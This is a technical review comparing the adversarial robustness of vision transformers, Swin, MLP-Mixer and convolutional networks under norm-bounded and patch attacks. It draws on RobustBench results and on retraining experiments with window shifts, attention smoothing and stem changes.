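RobustBench is a public leaderboard, not a controlled experiment. Its stated purpose is to track real progress, because many papers overestimate how robust their models are (*RobustBench*, 2020). Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who run it, generally reject defences with random components, an optimisation loop or gradients that vanish, since these can block an attack without making the model more robust.

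As of May 2026, the newest ImageNet models in its downloadable collection dated from 2024. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, Swin-L models took the first three places with 59.7%, 59.6% and 58.9%. A combination of Swin-L and ConvNeXtV2-L came fourth and ConvNeXt-L fifth, both with 58.5%. The best ViT, a ViT-B with a convolutional stem, scored 54.7%. The list includes no large ViT, so the ranking compares a base-size ViT with large Swin and ConvNeXt models.

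A model's rank on the list is weak evidence about its architecture. Two adversarially trained Swin-B models from different research groups scored 56.2% and 38.3% despite sharing the same basic design. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked models from the leaderboard without access to the target network's internals, and likewise concluded that architecture and size mattered little within a family of defences.

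Scores from separate benchmarks aren't interchangeable. The Swin-L that Liu and colleagues trained scored 62.3% in their own test and 59.6% on RobustBench, under the same type of attack with the same limit. Their ConvNeXt-L scored 60.1% and 58.5%, so Swin-L's lead was 2.2 points in their test but 1.1 on RobustBench.

### Why ranks can reverse between types of attack

Fu and colleagues tested the same released models with norm-bounded attacks and with Patch-Fool, their attack on a single token. The norm-bounded attacks could change each colour value by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a quarter of one brightness level. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

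| Attack | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 gradient steps, limit 0.001 | 53.7 | 35.0 | 38.8 |
| AutoAttack, limit 0.001 | 51.9 | 25.4 | 35.8 |
| Patch-Fool, one token | 6.3 | 24.0 | Not tested |

DeiT-small leads ResNet-50 by almost 19 points under the 20-step attack but trails it by almost 18 under the patch attack. The size of this reversal depends on the attack, since Croce and Hein's much stronger patch search nearly removed ResNet-50's advantage. Even if the two models tied under patch attacks, DeiT-small's lead under the 20-step attack would not have carried over.

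The two kinds of attack test different properties. A 224-pixel colour image has 150,528 values. For a very small limit ε, the loss L can rise by roughly

ε · Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|,

where the sum runs over every value xᵢ in the image. A norm-bounded attack at such a limit therefore measures how steeply the loss rises near the original image, added up over all the pixels.

A patch changes only 768 values, but it can move each one across its whole range. If it changes them by 0.5 on average, the ℓ2 size of the change (the square root of the summed squares) is at least 13.9. Changing every value in the image by 0.001 gives 0.39, about 36 times less. The slope at the original image is a poor predictor of how the network responds to a change as large as the patch's, especially when attention weights depend exponentially on their inputs.

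Attention maps fit this account. Fu and colleagues found that DeiT-small's attention changed little under a norm-bounded attack with a limit of 0.003, but a great deal under Patch-Fool. They illustrate this with example images, which suggest a mechanism but don't show how much of the accuracy drop it causes.

Model rankings can also change among norm-bounded attacks. Tang and colleagues found ViT more robust than ResNet under AutoAttack but less robust under a single-step gradient attack. DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt, a relative of ResNet, at a perturbation limit of 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. Since changing the limit alone can reverse a ranking, there is little reason to expect rankings to hold for patch attacks.

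The ranking of Swin and DeiT may also depend on the attack, but it reverses in the opposite direction to that of DeiT-small and ResNet-50. Against the 20-step attack, Fu and colleagues measured 47.2% for Swin-B and 52.2% for DeiT-B. Against one 16×16 block, Joshi and colleagues measured 73.1% for Swin-Base and 44.9% for DeiT3-Base. This comparison is less direct than the one between DeiT-small and ResNet-50, because the DeiT models come from different generations and the attacks from different papers. It is still a reason not to use Swin's place in RobustART, or its lead on RobustBench, to predict how vulnerable it is to patches.

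Adversarial training against norm-bounded attacks narrows the difference but does not remove it. Fu and colleagues trained DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18 this way with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Under a norm-bounded attack at 2/255, DeiT-tiny was more accurate than ResNet-18 (41.8% versus 37.2%). Under Patch-Fool, it was less accurate, both with one attacked token (22.5% versus 23.5%) and with two (6.3% versus 11.6%). The training raised DeiT-tiny's one-token accuracy from 4.0% to 22.5%, so it helps against patches, but much less than against the attack it was designed for.

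### Patch comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026), a newer comparison, does use patches, testing ten released classifiers on 5,000 ImageNet images from 100 classes. Its ten ready-made patches came from ImageNet-Patch, a public collection optimised against three convolutional networks, including ResNet-18, and not against any transformer. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 29.8% on ResNet-18 and from 82.7% to 60.9% on ResNet-50, but only from 85.1% to 82.7% on ViT-B/16 and from 85.7% to 83.7% on Swin-Tiny.

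These results measure transfer, or how well a patch works on a network it wasn't made for. ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny differ more from the source networks than ResNet-50 does, so their small losses don't show how they would fare against patches made for them. Kumar and Agarwal attribute the transformers' resistance to global attention, but Swin-Tiny restricts attention to windows in most of its layers and resisted the patches just as well.

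Patches made for convolutional networks can also transfer well to transformers. The realistic patches in *Vision Transformers*, which fooled some ViTs almost every time, came from attacks on convolutional object detectors. The experiment did not include comparisons with random noise or harmless patches, so part of the effect may come from covering up the image. It also did not test the effects of patch area and placement.

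## Models trained with the same recipe, and Swin retrained with different window shifts

Training two architectures with the same recipe removes much of the uncertainty that comes with released models, but DeiT and ResNet still differ in more than one component. Joshi and colleagues retrained Swin with four window shifts, which appears to be the only published experiment on windowed attention that changes a single setting and measures the effect under patch-like attacks.

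### DeiT and ResNet with the same training

Gu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 with exactly the settings designed for DeiT, then paired them with DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny. The first two rows of the table describe the networks, and the others give fooling rates in percent. All adversarial patches are 16×16 pixels and aligned with DeiT's tokens.

| | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-18 |
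|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 22 | 25 | 5 | 12 |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 79.9 | 78.8 | 72.2 | 69.4 |
| One patch, any wrong answer | 61.5 | 30.6 | 63.3 | 39.4 |
| Three patches, any wrong answer | 99.9 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 90.0 |
| One patch, one chosen wrong class | 24.9 | 7.4 | 32.3 | 15.4 |
| Natural corruption of 96 tokens | 7.4 | 18.2 | 14.6 | 31.6 |
| Natural corruption of all 196 tokens | 38.9 | 49.8 | 55.9 | 61.3 |

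A single patch fools DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet-50, and more than three times as often when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. DeiT-tiny is also fooled more often than ResNet-18, but these two models are less well matched because DeiT-tiny has fewer than half as many parameters.

The ranking reverses when noise, blur or similar damage replaces the attacker's pixels. With about half the tokens corrupted this way, DeiT-small makes fewer than half as many errors as ResNet-50. DeiT's weakness is therefore specific to pixels an attacker has optimised.

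Matching the recipe was necessary because training choices can have effects as large as this gap. In the supplement to *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?*, Gu and colleagues report results for ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with and without two techniques: weight standardisation, which rescales the weights of each filter, and group normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values in groups of channels. A patch fooled the plain network on 35.9% of images. This rose to 51.3% with weight standardisation, 52.6% with group normalisation and 71.1% with both, while clean accuracy stayed between 92.0% and 93.8%. The 35-point increase is larger than the 31-point gap between DeiT-small and ResNet-50, although results for small images in ten classes may not carry over to ImageNet.

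The matched models still differ in normalisation. ResNet uses batch normalisation, which relies on statistics gathered over many images, whereas DeiT uses layer normalisation, which rescales each token separately. The matched pairs can't show how much of the gap comes from normalisation and how much from attention or the stem.

### Swin, LeViT and MLP-Mixer

Gu and colleagues then trained a wider set of architectures and attacked each with a single aligned patch. All the convolutional networks were more robust than the ViT models. LeViT, which combines a convolutional stem with global attention, came in between, and Swin was about as robust as the convolutional networks.

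MLP-Mixer is the most informative model in the set. It cuts the image into the same separate squares as ViT and lets every token influence every other token in each layer, but it mixes the tokens with a small network with fixed weights instead of attention. An attacker who controls one token can change the content it passes on, but can't raise its weight the way a well-matched key does in attention. A patch fooled MLP-Mixer's base version on 31.4% of images, almost the same as ResNet-50's 30.6% and about half of DeiT-small's 61.5%.

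A token grid alone therefore doesn't produce DeiT's weakness, and neither does mixing across the whole image. Layer normalisation isn't enough to explain it either, because MLP-Mixer and Swin also use it. Gu and colleagues conclude that attention is responsible. This is the most plausible reading, but MLP-Mixer-B differs from DeiT-small in more than attention. It has 59 million parameters, compared with DeiT-small's 22 million, and Liu and colleagues, who designed Swin, list MLP-Mixer-B's clean accuracy as 76.4%.

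*Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* supports the finding when the attacker fully controls one block, but not when the changes are weaker or more scattered. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on 300 images.

| Attack | MLP-Mixer | ViT | DeiT | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 16×16 block, no limit on pixel values | 26.9 | 13.6 | 17.3 | 19.9 |
| 256 separate pixels | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 14.0 |
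| Five 16×16 blocks, each value changed by at most 1/255 | 6.0 | 15.3 | 6.3 | 31.2 |

MLP-Mixer does best of the four models when the attacker can change one block without limit. It does no better than ViT against changes to separate pixels, and worse than ViT when the attacker can make only tiny changes to five blocks. With 300 images, random error is up to about three points, so the 25-point gap between MLP-Mixer and ResNet-50 in the last row is real. MLP-Mixer has no attention, so something else must make it sensitive to these changes, and the token grid is one candidate. Attention seems to matter most when the attacker can change a single token drastically, which fits the fact that attention weights depend exponentially on their scores.

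LeViT's middle position is consistent with its convolutional stem being protective, but LeViT also shrinks its token grid between stages. Swin differs from DeiT in even more ways. Its first tokens are 4 pixels wide, and it classifies the image from the average of its final tokens instead of from a class token. Swin also adds a learned bias to each attention score. This bias depends only on the relative position of the two tokens, so the adversarial patch can't change it.

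The comparison also doesn't test Gu and colleagues' conjecture that local attention and shifted windows protect Swin, because it includes no Swin with global attention or without the shift.

### Smoothing the attention

If DeiT fails because a patch captures its attention, making attention harder to capture should help. Gu and colleagues tested this by dividing every attention score by a temperature T greater than 1 before computing the weights. In the earlier simplified calculation, a token fully controlled by the attacker, with a score of 8, received 94% of the attention. At T = 2 its share falls to 22%, and the attacker must raise the token's score to 16 to get back to 94%.

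Smoothing made the transformer more robust at several temperatures and rarely reduced its clean accuracy. Gu and colleagues treat this as confirmation that attention causes the vulnerability. But their explanation of why smoothing works assumes that nearly all the attention goes to the patch, and their measurements don't establish that. They found that on attacked images, the patch covered 0.51% of the image and contained 1.98% of the gradient for the correct class on DeiT-small and 0.42% on ResNet-50. The pixel with the largest gradient lay inside the patch in 8.3% of cases on DeiT-small and 0.17% on ResNet-50.

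A patch's share of the gradient is thus about four times its share of the image area on DeiT-small, and slightly less than its share of the area on ResNet-50. But in more than 90% of cases, the most sensitive pixel on DeiT-small is outside the patch. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to a pixel, and attention may be distributed differently, so this evidence supports only the weaker claim that patches affect DeiT disproportionately.

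Smoothing may also slow the attack rather than make the model safer. The gradient that passes through the attention weights is already small in ViT and DeiT, and a higher temperature shrinks it further. The attack by Lovisotto and colleagues targets attention scores directly, so it would be a harder test of the defence.

The same smoothing worked on LeViT but hardly changed Swin's robustness, which Gu and colleagues attribute to Swin's design. One interpretation is that patches fool Swin by some means other than capturing attention, so smoothing has nothing to correct. Another is that smoothing can do little to reduce a patch's influence in Swin's first layers, whether or not the patch attracts extra attention. An aligned patch can fill a third of a first-stage window, so it gets a third of the attention there even when attention is uniform.

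### A different attack that found no gap

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared the same two architectures as Gu and colleagues but found no disadvantage for DeiT. They trained DeiT-small and ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet, which gave clean accuracies of 76.8% and 76.9%. At first DeiT-small was far more robust to patches, but it had been trained with three kinds of augmentation that ResNet-50 had not. RandAugment applies random distortions, MixUp blends two training images, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. The researchers then retrained ResNet-50 with different combinations of these augmentations.

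| Model | Augmentation | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | All three | 76.8 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.9 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment | 77.5 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 | MixUp | 75.9 | 31.5 |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 77.2 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment and CutMix | 76.7 | 52.4 |
| ResNet-50 | All three | 76.4 | 48.6 |

CutMix alone raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy by 29 points, probably because it trains the network to recognise images that contain a rectangle pasted from another image. When both models are trained with all three augmentations, ResNet-50 reaches 48.6% and DeiT-small 47.7%. This is a fairer comparison than the 52.4% result that Bai and colleagues emphasise, which is the best of eight ResNet recipes against a single DeiT recipe.

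Gu and colleagues had also trained their ResNets with DeiT's augmentations, so missing CutMix can't explain why they found a large gap. The attacks, however, have little in common. Bai and colleagues used the Texture Patch Attack from Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, which needs only the model's output scores. It works in two stages:

1. **Building a dictionary of textures.** The attacker extracts texture statistics from ImageNet photographs with VGG19, a convolutional network, and groups them into 30 clusters for each of the 1,000 classes. An optimiser then generates one texture image for each cluster.
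2. **Placing the patches.** A program trained by trial and error, using the model's scores as its reward, chooses where to put a square patch, which texture to use and which part of the texture to copy. If the model still answers correctly, a second program adds another patch, and so on up to a limit.

The attacker therefore makes only five choices per patch: two coordinates in the image, a texture, and two coordinates in the texture. An attacker who optimises a 16×16 patch by gradient sets 768 values. This difference matters if transformers are weak because particular pixel patterns produce very high attention scores, since a dictionary of natural-looking textures is unlikely to contain those patterns. The textures also come from a convolutional network, which might make them better at fooling ResNet-50 than DeiT-small.

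Bai and colleagues allowed up to four patches covering at most 10% of the image. Converting their robust accuracies into fooling rates makes them easier to compare with Gu and colleagues' results. The last row comes from Croce and Hein, who searched over patch positions and attacked released models rather than a matched pair.

| Attack | Share of image | DeiT-small fooled (%) | ResNet-50 fooled (%) |
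|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four texture patches (Bai and colleagues) | Up to 10% | 38 | 36 |
| One optimised patch, average over positions (Gu and colleagues) | 0.5% | 61.5 | 30.6 |
| Four optimised patches (Gu and colleagues) | 2% | 100 | 87.2 |
| One optimised patch, best position found (Croce and Hein) | 0.5% | 100 | About 98 |

Four optimised patches fool both networks more than twice as often as the texture patches, while covering about a fifth of the area. The gap between DeiT-small and ResNet-50 is small under the texture attack, large under a gradient attack of moderate strength, and small again when the attack is strong enough to fool both networks almost every time.

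The type of attack probably explains most of the disagreement, though training also differed. Bai and colleagues trained for fewer passes over the training data and left out random erasing, which overwrites part of a training image and could itself affect robustness to patches. They also used different optimisers for ResNet-50 and DeiT-small. Running both attacks on the same pair of networks would settle the matter with little effort, but no published experiment appears to have done so.

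The two conclusions can also both be true. Bai and colleagues tested whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks and found that they are not. Gu and colleagues found that transformers are less robust to pixels optimised for a known token. A defender who expects attackers to have access to the model should give more weight to Gu and colleagues' result.

### Swin with shifts of zero to three tokens

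Joshi and colleagues retrained Swin with window shifts of 0, 1, 2 and 3 tokens, then ran their token attack with blocks of four sizes. The standard shift is 3, and a shift of 0 leaves the windows in the same place in every layer of a stage. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the fooling rate for the largest blocks in the last column.

| Shift | No attack | Side 1 | Side 4 | Side 8 | Side 16 | Fooling rate, side 16 |
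|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 71.6 | 60.3 | 33.5 | 58.6 |
| 1 | 82.0 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 64.0 | 36.2 | 55.9 |
| 2 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 75.2 | 66.8 | 42.5 | 48.2 |
| 3 | 81.9 | 79.9 | 74.4 | 64.6 | 38.1 | 53.5 |

The model without a shift is the least robust at every block size. Its clean accuracy is about one point lower than the others', which is too little to explain a gap of up to nine points under attack.

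Joshi and colleagues don't state how many blocks the attacker could change, but it was probably five, the number they used in their other experiment on block size. The scores also fit this number. The retrained Swin with the standard shift scored 38.1%, closer to the 30.7% that a released Swin of similar clean accuracy scored against five 16×16 blocks than to the 69.1% it scored against one. If the attacker could change five blocks, the attack covers 2.6% of the image in up to five separate places, so it isn't a test of a single patch.

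For 16-pixel blocks, robust accuracy rises by 2.7 points when the shift goes from 0 to 1 and by 6.3 points from 1 to 2, then falls by 4.4 points from 2 to 3. These results contradict Joshi and colleagues' statements that robustness increases with the shift and that the largest difference is between shifts of 0 and 1. The peak at a shift of 2 appears at all four block sizes, but every column comes from the same four trained networks, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

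There is no obvious geometric reason for the peak at a shift of 2. Any shift from 1 to 6 tokens lets influence from one window reach the same 14×14 block of tokens in the next layer. A shift of 3 divides each window most evenly between its old neighbours, so it should be best if the benefit comes from mixing across borders. The peak also doesn't come from how often window borders cut through the attacked blocks, because the first-stage borders cut 6 of the 14 blocks along each axis for every shift from 0 to 3. The simplest explanation is variation between training runs, since the table has only one result per shift. Repeating each run several times would show whether the difference between 2 and 3 is real and how reliable the advantage over a shift of 0 is.

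### What the shift does to tokens and windows

Joshi and colleagues attribute the result to overlap between tokens. They define the shift as "the number of pixels that overlap between consecutive tokens" and credit an operation they call patch merging. Neither description matches Liu and colleagues' published design. In that design, the shift moves only the window borders, so no pixel belongs to two tokens at any shift.

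Swin combines 2×2 groups of tokens between stages in a separate step that Liu and colleagues call patch merging. This step doesn't connect windows within a stage. The experiment varied only the shift, so it can't show whether merging makes a model more robust.

These results are not evidence that overlapping pixels in the first layers would help. Swin's tokens overlap only in the looser sense that, after an attention layer, each vector contains information from other tokens. ViT's tokens also overlap in this sense, since each one receives information from the whole image from the first layer onward, yet ViT was far less robust to five blocks.

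The remaining, narrower finding is that connecting the windows seems to make Swin more robust than leaving them isolated. This counts against the idea that windows protect Swin mainly by confining the damage, because the model without a shift confines it most and should then have been the most robust. Without a shift, the windows of successive stages nest inside one another, so a patch that doesn't cross the middle of the image can affect only one quarter of it until the last stage. With the standard shift, the patch's influence can spread across the whole image well before then.

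The finding fits the other half of the conjecture by Gu and colleagues, that a patch does less harm when it interacts with different tokens in successive layers. Without a shift, the same 49 tokens exchange information repeatedly within a stage, and a patch can fill a third of them in the first stage. A shift brings in tokens that the patch has not yet affected. This explanation is plausible but untested. Five scattered blocks could also affect all four quarters of the image, which would remove most of the benefit of confining their influence to separate windows, so a single patch might give a different result.

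The shift also explains only a small part of Swin's lead. When the attacker had five blocks, even the Swin without a shift kept 33.5% accuracy, while the released ViT kept 10.5% and DeiT3-Base 0.2%. The rest must come from the windows themselves, the smaller tokens, the shrinking grid, the relative position bias or the training. Swin's design does not protect it against larger patches either. As Shao increased the size of universal patches, the share of images on which they fooled Swin-B rose from 59.5% to 99.6%.

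### Later work on local attention

No published study appears to have trained the same transformer with several window sizes and attacked each version with patches. The closest later work changes other things at the same time, and its results disagree.

*Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) compares Swin with VMamba, which has a similar hierarchy of shrinking grids but no attention windows. VMamba scans across the image and passes a running summary from token to token. Under attacks that used the network's gradients, VMamba was more accurate than Swin over part of the range tested, by about 1 point for the tiny version and 8 to 9 points for the base versions. A network can therefore reach this level of robustness without windows, but the comparison doesn't show whether windows help a network that uses attention.

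A theoretical argument suggests that local attention could make a network more vulnerable to patches. *PatchGuard* (2025), an anomaly-detection paper unrelated to the 2020 defence of the same name, argues that an attacker can more easily change a token's vector when the token draws on only a few others. In a test on brain scans, images on which a ViT spread its attention over more tokens were less vulnerable to attack. The test compared different images on the same network, so the images themselves may account for the difference. A network trained with windows might also learn to compensate for attending to fewer tokens.

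Research on certified defences, which aim to prove that no patch up to a given size can change the answer, reaches the opposite conclusion, that locality helps. In a case study in *PatchGuard* (2020), large receptive fields made convolutional networks more vulnerable. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, replaced ViT's global attention with attention inside isolated bands of the image. They certified 41.7% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the area, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier method. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, built a ViT with small receptive fields and improved certified accuracy by more than 18 points over earlier defences of similar speed.

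Isolation helps in these systems because a later vote or masking step can discard or outweigh the few features that a patch can reach. Swin has no such step. Its last stage applies attention across the whole grid and averages the result, so a few badly corrupted positions can still affect the answer. This may be why the Swin without a shift was the least robust of the four that Joshi and colleagues trained, even though isolated windows support a certified defence.

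A much better test of windows would be to train DeiT, Swin, MLP-Mixer and Swin-Mixer with one recipe and attack all four with the same patches. Liu and colleagues also built Swin-Mixer, which applies Swin's hierarchy and shifted windows to MLP-Mixer. Its base version has 61 million parameters, close to MLP-Mixer-B's 59 million, and reached 81.3% clean accuracy with the shift and 80.3% without it. If Swin's design helps mainly by making attention harder to capture, the fooling rate should fall far more from DeiT to Swin than from MLP-Mixer to Swin-Mixer.

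A second experiment could vary only the window size. Liu and colleagues note that Swin's learned position biases can be interpolated to start fine-tuning with a different window size, so each version would not need to be trained from scratch. Widening the first-stage windows from 7×7 to 14×14 tokens would reduce the maximum share of a window that a 16×16-pixel patch can fill, from 33% to 8%, but would also let the patch's influence spread further in each layer. Testing single patches both inside a window and across its borders, with several training runs for each window size, would show which effect matters more.

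## Retraining experiments on stems and on the steps from ResNet to ConvNeXt

Researchers have changed the stem on its own and then retrained the network, as they have with Swin's window shift. Three papers do this with adversarial training, but most of their results are for norm-bounded attacks, not patches. Only Croce and Hein also attacked some of their retrained networks with patches, and the stem made little difference in those tests.

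### How the experiments work

The experimenter changes one component of a network and trains the new version against ℓ∞ attacks, which here may change each colour value by at most 4/255. The experimenter then tests the network on attacks that were not used in training. If two versions resist ℓ∞ attacks equally well but one does better against the unseen attacks, the component has affected how well the learned robustness transfers to other attacks.

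The usual unseen attacks limit the total change to the image. The ℓ2 limit is 2, and the ℓ1 limit, on the sum of the absolute changes, is 75. If an attacker changes each chosen colour value by 0.5, the ℓ2 limit allows 16 changes and the ℓ1 limit allows 150, while a 16×16 patch contains 768 values. Croce and Hein also ran an ℓ0 attack, which may set any 100 pixels freely. The ℓ1 and ℓ0 attacks resemble a patch more closely than the ℓ2 attack, but the attacker can scatter the changes across the image.

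### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T

Croce and Hein retraced the steps that turned a ResNet into ConvNeXt. They trained each version normally, then gave it 16 passes of adversarial training with one attack step per batch. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 images. GELU is a smooth replacement for ReLU, which sets negative values inside a network to zero.

| Version | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
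| ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt's number of blocks per stage | 62.0 | 27.5 | 18.5 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 61.8 | 29.6 | 13.6 |
| ResNet-50 with wider, depth-wise convolutions | 63.0 | 28.5 | 19.6 |
| ResNet-50 with a patchify stem | 61.4 | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| Patchify stem and depth-wise convolutions | 63.4 | 29.1 | 36.9 |
| Patchify stem and GELU | 64.4 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
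| Patchify stem, GELU and depth-wise convolutions | 64.6 | 35.0 | 38.2 |
| + ConvNeXt's number of blocks per stage | 66.3 | 35.5 | 39.3 |
| + blocks that widen in the middle | 66.0 | 33.3 | 28.9 |
| + fewer activations and normalisations | 64.6 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| + layer normalisation | 62.6 | 34.0 | 39.2 |
| + separate downsampling layers | 64.1 | 34.4 | 37.7 |
| All of ConvNeXt-T except Layer Scale | 65.2 | 36.5 | 36.7 |
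| Complete ConvNeXt-T | 65.2 | 37.9 | 29.5 |

The patchify stem raises accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from 16.7% to 35.4%. Under the ℓ∞ attack, accuracy falls by 0.7 points, which is within the random error of about 1.4 points for 1,000 images.

The components also interact. GELU adds 1.5 points under the ℓ∞ attack with ResNet's original stem but 6.0 points with the patchify stem, so testing each change only on the original ResNet would have missed most of its benefit. Adding depth-wise convolutions to the patchify stem and GELU brings the network to 35.0% under the same attack, not far below ConvNeXt-T's 37.9%.

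Some later steps have large effects on the ℓ2 score for no obvious reason. Switching to blocks that widen in the middle lowers it by 10 points, and removing some activations and normalisations restores 8 of them. Adding Layer Scale, a set of learned multipliers on each block's output, lowers it by 7. The table gives only one score per version, so these effects could be variation between training runs. Such variation is less likely to explain the stem's effect, because all eleven versions with a patchify stem score at least 28.9% under the ℓ2 attack and the four without one score at most 19.6%.

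### The dimensionality conjecture

Croce and Hein conjecture that the patchify stem works as a kind of dimensionality reduction, because it processes separate groups of pixels. For a change δ to d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞,

so the two ways of measuring a change can differ by a factor of up to √d. For the whole image, √d is 388. For the 48 values in a 4×4 square, it is only 6.9. If the network effectively works with smaller groups of values, the two kinds of attack become more alike, and training against one should help more against the other.

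The paper doesn't test this explanation, and "reduction" is only loosely accurate. With ResNet-50's usual 64 channels, a patchify stem turns the 48 values of each square into 64 numbers. But each output depends on only 48 input values, compared with 363 after ResNet's first convolution and pooling.

Even if the conjecture is right, it gives no reason to expect protection against patches, because a 16×16 patch can completely fill sixteen of these squares and the attacker can change each value by any amount.

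### Patch attacks on adversarially trained models

For their tests on unseen attacks, Croce and Hein trained three networks for 100 epochs: a ResNet-50 with GELU, a "modified" ResNet-50 with GELU, the patchify stem and depth-wise convolutions, and ConvNeXt-T. They compared these with four adversarially trained models from other groups. The patch attack searched positions on and off ViT's token grid. The frame attack changed a border 2 pixels wide, about 3.5% of the image. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 images.

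| Model | Clean | Patch | Frame | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, other group | 68.2 | 14.5 | 19.7 | 36.7 | 15.6 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| WideResNet-50-2, other group | 69.2 | 16.4 | 19.7 | 38.2 | 20.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| DeiT-small, other group | 66.4 | 21.4 | 25.8 | 35.6 | 40.1 | 21.7 | 24.5 |
| XCiT-small, other group | 72.8 | 18.7 | 21.6 | 41.7 | 45.3 | 22.2 | 20.8 |
| ResNet-50, retrained | 68.9 | 16.3 | 24.3 | 36.7 | 19.2 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
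| ResNet-50, modified | 69.9 | 17.1 | 20.8 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 70.7 | 21.9 | 18.7 | 46.2 | 30.6 | 9.2 | 16.4 |

The retrained and the modified ResNet-50 are the most useful pair to compare, since both have GELU and the same training schedule. The modified version gains 15.1 points under the ℓ2 attack and 7.9 under the ℓ0 attack, but only 0.8 under the patch attack.

Each patch score has a random error of about 1.2 points. If we treat the two scores as independent, their difference has an error of about 1.7 points, so the true effect could plausibly be between a loss of 2.5 points and a gain of 4. Testing both networks on the same images would reduce this error, but a 0.8-point gap would be statistically significant only if the networks disagreed on about 16 images or fewer, and two separately trained networks probably disagree on many more. We therefore can't tell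 whether the changes help slightly, but a gain as large as the one under the ℓ2 attack is very unlikely.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the stem, because the modified network also has depth-wise convolutions and was trained against a slightly different attack. With single-step training, both the modified ResNet and ConvNeXt-T showed catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the one-step attack used in training but not stronger ones. Croce and Hein fixed this by using up to three attack steps for the modified ResNet and up to two for ConvNeXt-T. They used two steps for the retrained ResNet-50.

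ConvNeXt-T has the highest patch score, 4.8 points above the modified ResNet-50. That gap is about 2.7 times its random error, so the random choice of images probably doesn't explain it. The stem doesn't explain it either, because both networks have a patchify stem. The order reverses under the frame attack. ConvNeXt-T scores 5.6 points higher than the retrained ResNet-50 against patches but 5.6 points lower against frames, so the networks' ranking can differ even between attacks confined to a small, fixed region.

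DeiT-small, which has a patchify stem, has a higher patch score than XCiT-small, which has a convolutional stem. The patch fooled 68% of the images that DeiT-small otherwise classified correctly, compared with 74% for XCiT-small. We would expect the opposite if a convolutional stem gave strong protection, but the two models also differ in attention and training recipe.

Robustness to ℓ2 attacks is a partial guide to robustness to patches. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.75, but the ℓ2 scores span 30 points and the patch scores only 7. Adversarial training raised patch accuracy by 13 points on ResNet-50 and 21 on DeiT-small, a larger effect than that of any of these differences in architecture.

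### Replacing patchify stems with convolutional ones

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, made the opposite change, replacing patchify stems with convolutional ones. Two of their networks were ViT-S, which is the same size as DeiT-small, and the isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which has 16-pixel tokens and a constant grid like ViT but uses depth-wise convolutions instead of attention. Both received the stem proposed by Xiao and colleagues, which has four 3×3 convolutions at stride 2. ConvNeXt-T needs a finer grid, so its new stem has only two such convolutions.

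Each network was trained with several recipes. The basic recipe starts from random weights and runs for 50 passes over the training data, with random cropping as the only augmentation. The full recipe starts from the weights of a well-trained ordinary network and runs for 300 passes with heavy augmentation. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on 5,000 images, with a random error of at most 0.7 percentage points.

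| Network and stem | Basic ℓ∞ | Basic ℓ2 | Basic ℓ1 | Full ℓ∞ | Full ℓ2 | Full ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, patchify | 31.8 | 35.5 | 15.1 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| ViT-S, convolutional | 34.4 | 39.2 | 20.4 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, patchify | 31.7 | 20.8 | 4.0 | 44.2 | 36.6 | 14.9 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional | 33.5 | 40.0 | 23.8 | 45.9 | 49.2 | 27.9 |
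| ConvNeXt-T, patchify | 37.1 | 28.9 | 8.8 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional | 37.6 | 40.2 | 18.6 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |

The convolutional stem improves every score. Under the full recipe, it adds 10 to 13 points against each of the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, but only 1 to 4 against the ℓ∞ attack used in training. It increases ConvNeXt-T's parameters by 0.1% and its computation by 2.9%.

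These results count against the dimensionality conjecture, at least as a general rule. Each output of ConvNeXt-T's new stem depends on an overlapping 7×7 region, or 147 values, instead of a separate group of 48. If small, separate groups made robustness carry over to ℓ2 attacks, the new stem should have done worse. Singh and colleagues leave the reason for the improvement open.

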